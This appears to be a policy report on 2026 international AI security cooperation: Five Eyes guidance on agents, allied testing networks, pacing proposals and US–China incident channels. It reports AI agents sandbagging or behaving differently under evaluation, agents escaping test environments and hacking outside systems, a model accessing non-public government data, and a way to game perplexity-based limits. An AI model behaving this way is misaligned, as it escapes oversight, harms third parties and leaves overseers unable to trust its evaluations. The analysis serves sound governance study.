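| 1 May | Guidance on AI agents | Six cyber agencies from the Five Eyes | Nothing; it advises organisations | – |
| 22 June | Statement on AI and cyber risk | Heads of the same six agencies | Nothing new; it advises organisations | – |
| July | Guidance on evaluation | The Network's ten members | To agree on further good practice, especially for agents | – |
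| 25–26 August | Sydney communiqué | Interior and security ministers of the Five Eyes | To work with industry, including on timely access to frontier models | Which kinds of model may need more government scrutiny |
| 13 October | UK–Canada partnership | The two governments | Better information sharing, regular technical exchanges and work on standards | Staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations |

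### Advice on AI agents

The Five Eyes' joint technical guidance of 2026 deals with AI agents. CISA, the American cyber defence agency, wrote it with the NSA and the national cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, and announced it on 1 May (CISA, 2026).

Much of the advice concerns permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the example of an agent that installs updates on a company's devices and can therefore change almost any file. An insider who isn't allowed to delete the firewall logs asks the agent to apply a security patch and clean up the logs. The agent has permission to do both, and it does, destroying the record of what had passed through the firewall. Security engineers call a program that people can misuse in this way a "confused deputy".

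To prevent this, the agencies recommend giving an agent only the rights its current task needs, with credentials that expire when the task ends. The system should check those rights at every request instead of only at start-up. The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to ask first whether they need to do the task at all. In the same document, they acknowledge that agents increasingly work in critical infrastructure and defence. A power company that fully followed the advice would have to remove agents from its most important systems, but the advice is not binding.

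The cyber agencies warned that AI agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, and that some AI systems have hidden their abilities or given false information. A good score may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent will act in a real hospital or bank, which is a problem for any coalition that hopes to rely on testing. The AI institutes had seen a hint of this in their third joint exercise, when a few agents seemed to notice that they were in a simulation. The agencies urged organisations to develop tests designed for agents and share the findings, but did not set up their own channel for sharing them.

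### The statement of 22 June

Seven weeks later, the heads of the same six agencies addressed company boards in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They predicted that frontier models would exceed industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, on a timeline of months rather than years.

The Five Eyes agencies did not say exactly what would happen within months. CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* took them to mean that hacking abilities like those of Fable 5 would become broadly available within the year. The agencies named no model, gave no figures and, as CyberScoop noted, cited no secret sources, so readers can't tell whether the forecast came from intercepted messages, briefings by developers or published tests. The British institute's published tests would have been enough to justify concern.

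The agencies listed five precautions: cutting unnecessary connections, installing security updates faster, dealing with unsupported systems, tightening control over who can log in, and rehearsing for a break-in. They admitted that none of this was new. But old advice can matter more when attackers speed up, and installing updates quickly is the clearest example.

Suppose a hospital installs updates every 30 days, and developers announce flaws at random times in between. If criminals need 20 days to turn an announcement into a working attack, the hospital will be exposed to about a third of the flaws, because it will have fixed the rest by then. Its exposure will average under two days across all flaws. If AI cuts the criminals' time to three days, the hospital will be exposed to nine flaws in ten, and the average will rise to about 12 days, roughly a sevenfold increase with the same update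 schedule. The Record's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm about AI's threat to cybersecurity* reports that CISA had recently told US federal agencies to use a triage system to decide which flaws they must fix in less than three days.

The agencies also urged defenders to use AI, since their adversaries already did. Ten days earlier, the American order had cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so companies in London and Sydney could not use either model, though they could still follow the advice with other models on sale. Two of the statement's six signatories worked for the US government, but they had no power to lift the order, and the statement does not mention it.

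The statement does not commit the five governments to test models together or to check what developers are doing. The agencies called their partnership "deep and transparent" and stressed the importance of sharing information about cyber threats, which they had been doing for years. They may well do more in secret. In public, they warned hospitals and banks about frontier models but gave allied governments no new way to examine them.

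### What the ministers committed to in Sydney

Police, border and counter-terrorism ministries from the same five countries cooperate through a separate forum, the Five Country Ministerial. The ministers met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August 2026. Their communiqué, in the Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), has a short section on AI and national security.

In its firmest sentence, the ministers "have committed to deepen collaboration with industry", including "enabling timely access to frontier models". The access is meant to support secure innovation and strengthen cyber security.

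They did not say who should get access. It could be the AI institutes, which need a model early to test it, or the many hospitals and water companies that would use it to look for flaws in their own systems. They also did not say how soon "timely" is or what happens if a company refuses.

The sentence also does not clearly cover the problem the allies faced in June, when Anthropic was willing to serve British customers and the US government stopped it. A promise to collaborate with industry does not prevent another such order, which would again come from the Commerce Department rather than an interior ministry. Still, the US government named timely access as an aim it shares with four allies, about ten weeks after one of its officials had dismissed the idea of exempting even a G7 ally. British or Australian officials can quote that commitment in the next dispute.

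Within a week of the Sydney meeting, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the British institute to test. This gave Britain its first fair grounds to complain that it had not received timely access, but Anthropic had promised nothing in Sydney, and the ministers had not agreed on a procedure for complaints.

The text is weaker still on scrutiny of models. The ministers "discussed" the security implications of AI models and the "characteristics of an artificial intelligence model that may require additional government scrutiny". They did not agree on a list of characteristics or a threshold, or say what the scrutiny would involve, although some commentary has reported the discussion as a commitment.

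An agreed list would be valuable but difficult to write. The five could, for example, have chosen the ability to take over the British institute's simulated company network in at least half of all attempts. The April version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, would have fallen below that threshold, and the May version, which succeeded in 6, would have crossed it. The governments would also have to agree on the number of attempts, the token limit and the instructions, since these can change the result. Another difficulty is that the US government had classified its own threshold for the voluntary early-access arrangement it created in June. Its officials might have been able to describe that threshold to colleagues with clearances, but they could hardly have put it in a public communiqué.

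The ministers also shared lessons from "respective national artificial intelligence tabletop exercises", in which officials talk through an invented crisis to find out who would do what. They published neither the scenarios nor the lessons. Sharing lessons is useful because one government may have discovered, for example, that its officials didn't know whom to call at an AI company. But separate national exercises can't show how long a warning takes to get from one country to another. To test that, the five countries would have to run a joint exercise, with real officials deciding whether to release each other's intelligence.

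The rest of the communiqué discusses AI as a tool for crime. The ministers blamed it for much of the growth in online fraud and warned that terrorists could use it to produce propaganda and plan attacks. They agreed to jointly assess emerging terrorist threats, including the radicalisation of young people online. The five countries have much more experience sharing information about dangerous people than examining dangerous AI models.

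### Britain looks for partners beyond the Five Eyes

In late April Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said the UK would work on AI security with other middle powers such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). The British institute had just published its first tests of Claude Mythos, and Kendall said many countries wanted to learn from its work. She added that this should not weaken Britain's relationship with the United States. According to Reuters, five American companies control about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

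Kendall's offer made sense because Britain could teach Berlin its testing methods. A government can learn to design a hacking test, read an agent's transcripts and spot a faulty score without owning a large data centre. But the tests of Mythos had attracted attention because Anthropic had let the British institute use the model, and Britain couldn't pass that access on to Berlin.

Kendall also promised that Britain would publish good practice on evaluation at the next meeting of the institutes, in July. That meeting took place in Seoul, alongside a large machine learning conference, and the Network completed its first guidance document on best practice at the same time. The document is for third-party evaluators, the outside companies and research groups that test models for others. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes four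 parts:

- how to decide what a test is for and choose a benchmark that suits the purpose
- how to keep results comparable, both when the model produces its answers and when the evaluator scores them
- how to improve elicitation through repeated attempts
- how to run the test, keep logs and find faults

These parts closely follow from what went wrong in the Network's own exercises, and may help outside evaluators avoid the same mistakes. The guidance also complements an existing American publication on the subject, so American evaluators should be able to follow both.

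Three institutes also took up questions that the Network had left open in February. Singapore's institute considered how to test a complete AI system in realistic environments, measuring both the result and how the system reached it. France's asked what to test first when money and time are short. It advised evaluators to identify the decision a test will inform and the results that would change it, then start with light tests that show whether deeper ones are worthwhile.

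Canada's institute addressed the hardest question for a coalition, which is what to share. It argued for being as open as possible about a test's purpose and method while withholding dangerous details, such as biological or hacking datasets and successful ways around a model's safeguards. This is a sensible rule for publication, but governments still have to work out how they could exchange the withheld details among themselves.

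The Network is one of many groups working on standards. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* criticizes these efforts as "a cacophony rather than solutions", citing a Japanese-led project in the G7, the EU's AI law, a classified American benchmarking process and a UN scientific panel. The criticism is partly fair, since a developer could face several tests for the same danger. But the Network's guidance is about how to measure, and regulators in Brussels and Tokyo could use the same measurements while drawing different conclusions. The clash would be over rules for responding to a dangerous score.

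### The UK–Canada partnership of 13 October

The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) contains the year's most detailed promises. In it, Britain and Canada renewed on 13 October an AI safety partnership they had first announced in May 2024. Canada's AI minister had brought like-minded colleagues together in September to discuss safety.

The two governments said they "will enhance" their information sharing, using "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". They will also set up regular exchanges between experts on what frontier models can do, what risks are emerging and how to test for them. They also firmly promised to work on technical standards. These should be interoperable, so that a company or government could use one country's standards alongside the other's, and should make it easier for each country to recognise good security practices.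 This does not commit either government to accepting the other's test results.

The governments are only "exploring" staff exchanges and "coordinated evaluation activities". Britain and the United States used the same verb for staff exchanges in their April 2024 memorandum. Coordinated evaluations could change Canada's role considerably, because it has no documented model runs in any of the Network's three joint exercises. They could also amount to little more than the two institutes telling each other which models they plan to test.

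Five Eyes channels could carry the dangerous findings that the Network has no confidential way to exchange. Suppose the British institute finds that an unreleased model can disable a water plant's controls. A British agency could send the finding in a classified report to a cleared official in Ottawa, over a secure system that both countries already trust. Canada could then warn its water companies before the model went on sale.

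The institute's contract with the developer might still forbid sharing the result, even with an ally. Once the finding had entered the intelligence system, the third-party rule would probably apply, and Canada would then need British consent to pass it to the French or Japanese institute, its partners in the Network. The intelligence channel, which makes it safe to tell Canada, could therefore make it harder to tell Japan unless Britain also wrote a version for wider release at the start.

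Britain has a similar arrangement with Australia. A memorandum between their institutes covers sharing information on frontier capabilities, exchanging research and collaborating on evaluation, partly with cyber-attacks in mind, according to Digital Watch's *United Kingdom and Australia tighten alliance on AI security risks*. Counting the American memorandum of 2024, the British institute has separate agreements with counterparts in three of the other four Five Eyes countries. Separate agreements are easier to negotiate than a single text for all five, but a finding that Canada shares with Britain will not automatically reach Australia.

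Canada has gone further in cooperating with Britain than the other countries Kendall named in April. France and Britain signed the Paris declaration in November, but Germany was not among the first nine governments to sign it.

Defence alliances have played little visible part in this. AUKUS, the defence technology partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, issued a ministerial statement on 30 May. The UK government's summary, *AUKUS Defence Ministerial Joint Statement* (2026), mentions a first "signature project" but nothing specific to frontier models. NATO's AI strategy, last revised in 2024, is mainly about how allied forces should adopt and test AI for their own use.

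### Whether middle powers can act without Washington

The June order turned a long-running debate about technology policy into a question of security. In early July, researchers told MPs that Britain could not rely on continued access to the most advanced AI, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access to* (2026). A day later, a House of Commons committee warned that the country "may not be able to count even on its allies for access to technologies".

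Some researchers had already argued that middle powers should develop more of their own capacity. In February, Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) made the case for "sovereign AI" strategies, which would let a country influence, develop and deploy AI in its own interest. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the think tank Brookings, has since described how several countries could do this together through "modular sovereignty", in which they would secure control of the parts of AI that matter most to them and accept depending on others for the rest.

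Under this plan, Europe, Japan and South Korea would pool resources that need scale, such as large training runs, data centres, testing and some datasets. Each would keep control of the applications built on top. They would concentrate on industrial AI for sectors such as power grids, railways and hospitals, where a buyer may care more about who controls a system than about its price. The governments would also make binding promises to buy from one another's companies, giving them steady income and data from real use.

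The countries do have something to build on. Japan's Noetra project, which has 44 investors, is developing models for robots and factories and plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips. If each chip matched four of the H100-class chips in the earlier examples, the cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 26 days. Epoch AI classed eight South Korean models as notable in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. The group would also have South Korea's memory chips and Europe's chipmaking equipment.

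One objection is that none of this produces a frontier model. *Sovereignty through managed dependence* (Merchant, 2026) starts from the fact that only the United States and China develop frontier AI, which leaves Australia structurally dependent on Washington. Bennett School (2026) calls total self-reliance in AI "an illusion". Even Noetra uses American chips, and a US export rule could stop the supply.

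Money is another limit. The EU hopes its plan for up to seven very large data centres will attract €30 billion (about $35 billion) in public and private funds. Five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026 alone, much of it for AI. The European total, spread over several years, is about 5 per cent of that. Brookings estimates that a credible joint effort in industrial AI would need several hundred billion dollars, and concedes that existing European and national funds could supply only tens of billions. Joint European borrowing could raise more, but member states would have to agree unanimously on parts of the budget, and they still compete to host each data centre.

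Washington might also object. Brookings expects that the US could attach conditions to chip licences, threaten tariffs or use its security relationships to discourage countries from taking part. A draft State Department letter that Reuters reported in August gives some reason for this concern. The draft, addressed to the 35 signatories of June's AI statement, said that joining Pax Silica was incompatible with membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was evidently a Chinese-led AI organisation that Kazakhstan had joined, but the draft did not name China, and its wording could also cover a project run from Tokyo and Brussels. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

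Supporters disagree about how hard middle powers should push back. Leicht has urged them to strengthen their negotiating positions, and in *Import Imperatives* he now wants them to plan seriously for importing frontier AI. He warns against assuming that the best models will always be on sale. Brookings would rather they not use Europe's chipmaking machines or Korea's memory chips as weapons, because a threat could start the confrontation they want to avoid. The United Arab Emirates took a third course, giving up hopes of full independence and using its money and energy to bargain for American models and data centres. Chatham House describes it as "a valued partner, not a vassal state". Few middle powers can offer as much cheap energy and capital as the Emirates, though the Netherlands and Japan have other things to trade.

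Much of this argument is about industry, and Japan could not use a good model for factory robots to find out whether Mythos can break into its power stations. On security, middle powers can already agree on testing methods, warn one another about attacks, and test any open-weight model without Washington's permission. They can't examine an unreleased American model unless its developer lets them, and building a comparable one would take more money and chips than they are likely to assemble soon.

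Brookings suggests keeping open-weight models ready as a fallback for when access to closed ones fails, a modest step that would have helped in June. Anthropic's tests of Kimi K2.7 had shown that a weaker model can find some of the same flaws as a stronger one. A Belgian water company with such a model on its own computers could have kept looking for security flaws during the eighteen-day shutdown. It would first have needed assurance that the model had no hidden back door and was hard to hijack. The allied institutes could jointly test for both on hardware they already have.

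## Slowing AI development and whether China must be included, July to December 2026

In the first half of 2026, allied governments mostly wanted access to frontier models so that they could use and test them. In July, people who build those models began asking for a way to slow their own industry down, which is harder to provide than access. This is usually called pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast the capabilities of frontier models grow. Testing the models that a company hands over can't show whether it has slowed down, and a company that does slow down will want proof that its competitors, some of which are in China, are doing the same.

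### An open letter from inside the labs

On 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in which they asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller companies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei was one of them. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatories a day later.

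The letter was mainly about automated AI development, in which models do much of the work of building their successors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how concern about this grew. On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism. It disclosed that Claude now wrote more than 80 per cent of its internal code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. On 21 July, a week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two other companies.

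OpenAI endorsed the letter, saying it expected that at some point "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement" and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi argues for starting early because, if nobody prepares, companies and governments will either fail to coordinate when they need to or have to use much worse methods.

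Axios described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Each might like all of them to slow down, but any company that does so alone falls behind. Reliable proof that the others have stopped solves only part of this problem. It may be enough to stop a company that keeps going because it fears the others will. But if a company would rather race even when it is sure that everyone else has stopped, someone also has to penalise it. It isn't clear which description fits the leading labs, and the answer may differ between them.

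Evidence of cheating has to arrive quickly, even if it is imperfect. If a company cheats for a month before the others notice, it gains roughly a month, and the others can resume development. After a year of undetected cheating, they might not be able to catch up, particularly if the company was using its models to do its research by then.

### What a company would have to prove

Several quite different promises go under the name of pacing, and each needs its own evidence.

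| Promise | What a checker would need to see |
|---|---|
| We tested this model before we released it | The model and the test results |
| We trained nothing above 10²⁶ FLOP | Every large cluster, and what its chips did |
| We have no model above an agreed level of ability | Every capable model in the company, released or not |
| We waited 60 days before letting our new model help to build the next one | Who used the model inside the company, and for what |

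The first is a promise about testing, which the AI institutes can already check when a company cooperates. Most of the research on verification is about checking the limit on compute with chip counts, network taps and power sensors.

Those instruments would hardly help with the last promise. A model uses inference both to fix a customer's code and to fix the code for its own successor, on the same kind of chip and with much the same power use. To tell the two apart, a checker would have to read the company's internal records and talk to its staff.

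### Evaluators with an employee's access

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) restates the three steps he proposed in a September essay. First, AI companies would take in embedded evaluators, outside safety testers who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Second, democratic governments and industry would work together to govern the pace of AI. Third, the United States would seek to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call, according to *AI leaders beg*, a December Axios article.

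Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally, and by November it had begun working with embedded evaluators. The nearest equivalent may be in banking, where American supervisors keep examiners permanently at the largest banks. An examiner who is there every day can notice things that a tester who receives a finished model two weeks before its release can't, such as a project changing its name or a team no longer writing things down.

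But a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can send them home, which a bank can't do with its examiners. The company can also steer them away from the project that matters, and it initially decides what they may tell outsiders. If an evaluator finds that the company has broken a promise but may report this only to the company, competitors and governments gain no assurance.

Embedded evaluators would be useful to allies if some came from allied institutes, much as the Five Eyes agencies lend each other staff. Their access would be less certain at an AI company. Under the June order, a British evaluator working in San Francisco would have lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the same evening. An agreement on evaluators would have to settle their access with the Commerce Department as well as with the company.

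### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six American companies signed a one-page accord on frontier models. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for artificial intelligence, and that day he also ordered federal agencies to use it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

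- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep models from getting into other people's systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether someone fixes the problems they reveal
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

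The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, but the accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

The text is short but covers a good deal, and its third layer comes close to Amodei's first step. However, an external auditor may visit once a year, while an embedded evaluator is there all the time. The four layers do not limit speed, so a company could satisfy all of them and still double the pace of its research, as long as its controls kept up. They also give allied governments no role, although a company could presumably choose the British institute as its outside evaluator.

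Amodei and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, both welcomed the accord, but Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Basu treats the accord as the formal adoption of self-regulation after a series of safety failures, including cases where models from three signatories got into systems outside their tests.

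### Amodei's outline for a law

In November Amodei went further and proposed principles for legislation. He would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. Of the other two principles, one would set speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which each generation of models builds the next with little human involvement, and the other would control the pace of the frontier as a whole. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before letting a much stronger model help build its successor.

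If a generation of models normally takes six months, adding a wait of 60 to 90 days would cut the pace of development by between a quarter and a third. The real effect would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait. If models eventually made it possible to develop a generation in one month, the same wait would cut the pace by two-thirds or more. The wait would therefore have little effect at today's speeds and a large effect in the situation that the July signatories feared, which seems desirable.

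Amodei still rejects stopping or pausing AI development, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that companies can build it safely. This is in slight tension with Anthropic's call in June for a pause mechanism. The two positions are compatible if the mechanism is meant for an emergency, but it matters to governments that want one that its best-known supporter in the industry doesn't expect to use it.

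### OpenAI's limits and the search for a yardstick

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a different proposal on 30 November. The labs would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and revise them over time. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing a limit. Altman and Brockman added that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

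Such limits need a measure of ability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time, and for each token it gives a probability *p* to the one that actually comes next. For a passage of *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing at random among four options. A lower perplexity is better. The measure is attractive because it needs no judge models or simulated company networks, and because it changes fairly smoothly as models improve, so a regulator could see a limit approaching.

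Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit based on perplexity would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward success. That can make a model much better at hacking a network without making it better at predicting the next word of a novel.

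A company could game a limit based on perplexity by programming its model to report a mixture, half its true predictions and half an even spread over all 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The probability of nearly every correct token would fall by about half, so the perplexity would roughly double. But the model's first choice of token would stay the same, so it would be just as useful to someone who wants code. A checker who saw only the reported probabilities could mistake a model well over the limit for one well under it. To catch the trick, the checker would need access to the model itself and test passages that the company hadn't seen.

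Kaplan's objections seem strong enough to rule out perplexity as the only measure, but it could still be one of several, perhaps alongside the compute used and the results of agreed hacking and biology tests. A company would find it harder to fake all of them consistently. Allies already know that measurements can differ even when nobody is trying to cheat, because three institutes once gave Llama three different reading scores.

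### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which is when an industry gets its regulator to protect established companies instead of the public. The suspicion is reasonable. Anthropic was about to go public, and Basu reports that its leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

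How well the charge of capture fits depends on the rule. Testing requirements with a fixed cost do favour large companies, unless they apply only above a high threshold. A limit at the frontier instead holds back the leaders first and lets everyone behind them catch up, so it would be an odd choice for Anthropic if the company wanted to protect its position. The limit would look more like capture if the same law also kept newcomers from reaching it, or if the leading labs set it.

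Self-regulation arguably has more of the same weakness, since under the accord that Sacks welcomed, the six companies meet to write their own standards. Sacks could answer that a company can leave a voluntary arrangement but not a law, and that the June order showed how suddenly officials may use such powers. That is a good reason to put notice periods and appeals into a law. It is less convincing as an argument against having one, because the labs may need the government's help to slow down together even if they trust one another completely. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce.

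### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Everything so far concerns American companies, and the obvious objection to slowing them is that Chinese companies would carry on. The American and Chinese governments discussed AI at three summits in 2026. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, they agreed to establish shared guardrails for advanced models, according to MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026). Officials then planned talks on AI for September. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, expected the talks to begin by defining basic terms such as "frontier model" (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*).

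Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September. The White House's fact sheet on the outcome of the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), has two items on AI, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes alongside the Chinese version. The two countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with a further exchange due by November, and agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese text is nearly identical but uses the term AI instead of SI.

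The US and Chinese governments promised to hold talks and set up an emergency channel. Neither promised to accept limits, conduct tests or allow inspections by the other side. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, described an earlier, slightly more specific proposal for a system covering incidents that threaten national security.

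Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, leads for the American side. In a speech on 10 November, he said the countries were setting up the channel, and he wanted the dialogue to cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). China's public summary did not list that subject. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert.

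These gaps matter because one side could mistake a technical event for an attack if the two have no shared criteria, as Christopher LaRoche warns in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes. If an American agent escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in July, and got into a Chinese electricity company's computers, Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from American servers. Washington could tell Beijing it was an accident, but Beijing could not check this directly, and the records that would prove it might reveal what the model can do. Washington could also say that the company would shut the agent down at a specific time, such as 3:40 a.m., and the engineers could check whether the intrusion stopped then. Officials could work out procedures like this in advance with little effort.

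The Cold War also offers a model for defining the trigger. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. An AI version would be harder to write, because models cause small incidents all the time. OpenAI disclosed that in June one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that reports Medicare statistics, and said it had found no evidence that the model accessed individual patients' records. The new channel does not cover Australia, though it is a Five Eyes ally.

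Experts were cautiously positive. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) observed in *Before the first AI crisis* that the Washington summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, but argued that the US and Chinese governments need to get into the habit of talking before the first crisis. In *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Associated Press reporter Wu (2026) reported a parallel plan for a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries.

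At their third summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They had agreed to something similar in Beijing six months earlier, so either the first agreement had not produced any guardrails or the second added something that neither side explained. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That commitment may be their most important on AI and, judging by Harack and colleagues' conclusions about weapons, the hardest to check.

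At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in the same city, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The United States had tightened its limits on AI chips for China just before the summit, and analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the new curbs would test the détente.

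### Allies first or China first

People who want some form of pacing disagree about whom to approach first. Amodei would first build the coalition of democracies, keep the best chips inside it, and deal with China from a position of strength. Harding (2026), in *Xi Comes to Washington*, a brief for the conservative Heritage Foundation, shares part of this view but not the interest in pacing. He urged Trump not to trade away American leverage on technology, and to judge the summit by whether the two sides carry out their commitments rather than by how many new ones they announce.

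One practical reason to start with allies is that Britain and the United States could begin verification trials next year, while China might take a decade to agree to any. Another reason is that the most capable public models are still American, so a pact covering only the United States and its allies would apply to the companies that currently lead AI development.

Opponents of a pact among allies only argue that it would verify the wrong countries. Britain, Japan and Canada are not about to train a dangerous model in secret, so inspecting their data centres would not reassure anyone worried about a race. The United States and China fear each other, and each needs proof of what the other is doing.

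The objection gets stronger with time. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead of Chinese ones, and they alone delay each new generation by 60 to 90 days. If Chinese companies keep their current pace, they catch up after three or four generations. Chip controls could make this take longer, and Chinese developers who learn from American models would also slow down somewhat. But repeated delays would eventually use up the lead, and the allies would be more tempted to abandon them as it shrank. Pacing among allies can allow time to reach an agreement with China, but it can't replace one.

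*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI, is the most detailed design that starts with the United States and China, which would lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would be legal, but developers would have to declare them and accept monitoring. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s would have to keep them in a registered, monitored site. The parties would also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes it easier to cheat on the agreement.

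These limits are very low. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some twenty times the level at which training would be banned. Sixteen H100s, which fit in two servers, perform about 5.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP a day under the assumptions used earlier for larger sites. They would need 18 days to reach the lower threshold and about five years to reach the ban. The limits are designed so that a cheat using only the unregistered chips the rules allow would make slow progress. But inspectors would have to account for nearly every machine room with AI chips in it, and satellites can reliably find only sites several hundred times larger. Scher and his colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

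Much of the dispute is about how exclusion would affect China's willingness to cooperate. Amodei expects a strong coalition to give outsiders a reason to join or bargain, but Beijing may see the situation differently. Chinese commentators argued before the September summit that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the race, citing the AI partnerships that China had formed with 28 countries in July (Asia Times (2026)). If China's leaders believe this, they have as much reason to wait for a stronger position as Amodei has to use the present one. In public, Xi told Trump that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths, "not guard against each other", and that AI must stay under human control, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). The first part is a polite request to end the chip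 controls. The second is easy to say, but American negotiators could ask him how he proposes to demonstrate it.

The plan to bargain from strength also leaves unclear what China would get in return for accepting inspection. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls in place. Belfield's design could offer chips, but if the controls are not negotiable, China would have to be offered something else. The most likely offer is proof that American companies have slowed down too, which would mean giving Chinese officials evidence about what happens inside American data centres. Few supporters of the allied coalition have said whether they would accept that.

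The history of nuclear controls supports both sides. After India's nuclear test in 1974, the Soviet Union and every current G7 member except Italy began meeting in London to agree on rules for nuclear exports. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals, but neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. The United States and China may similarly share an interest in keeping the most dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals, and they could pursue it without first settling who is ahead.

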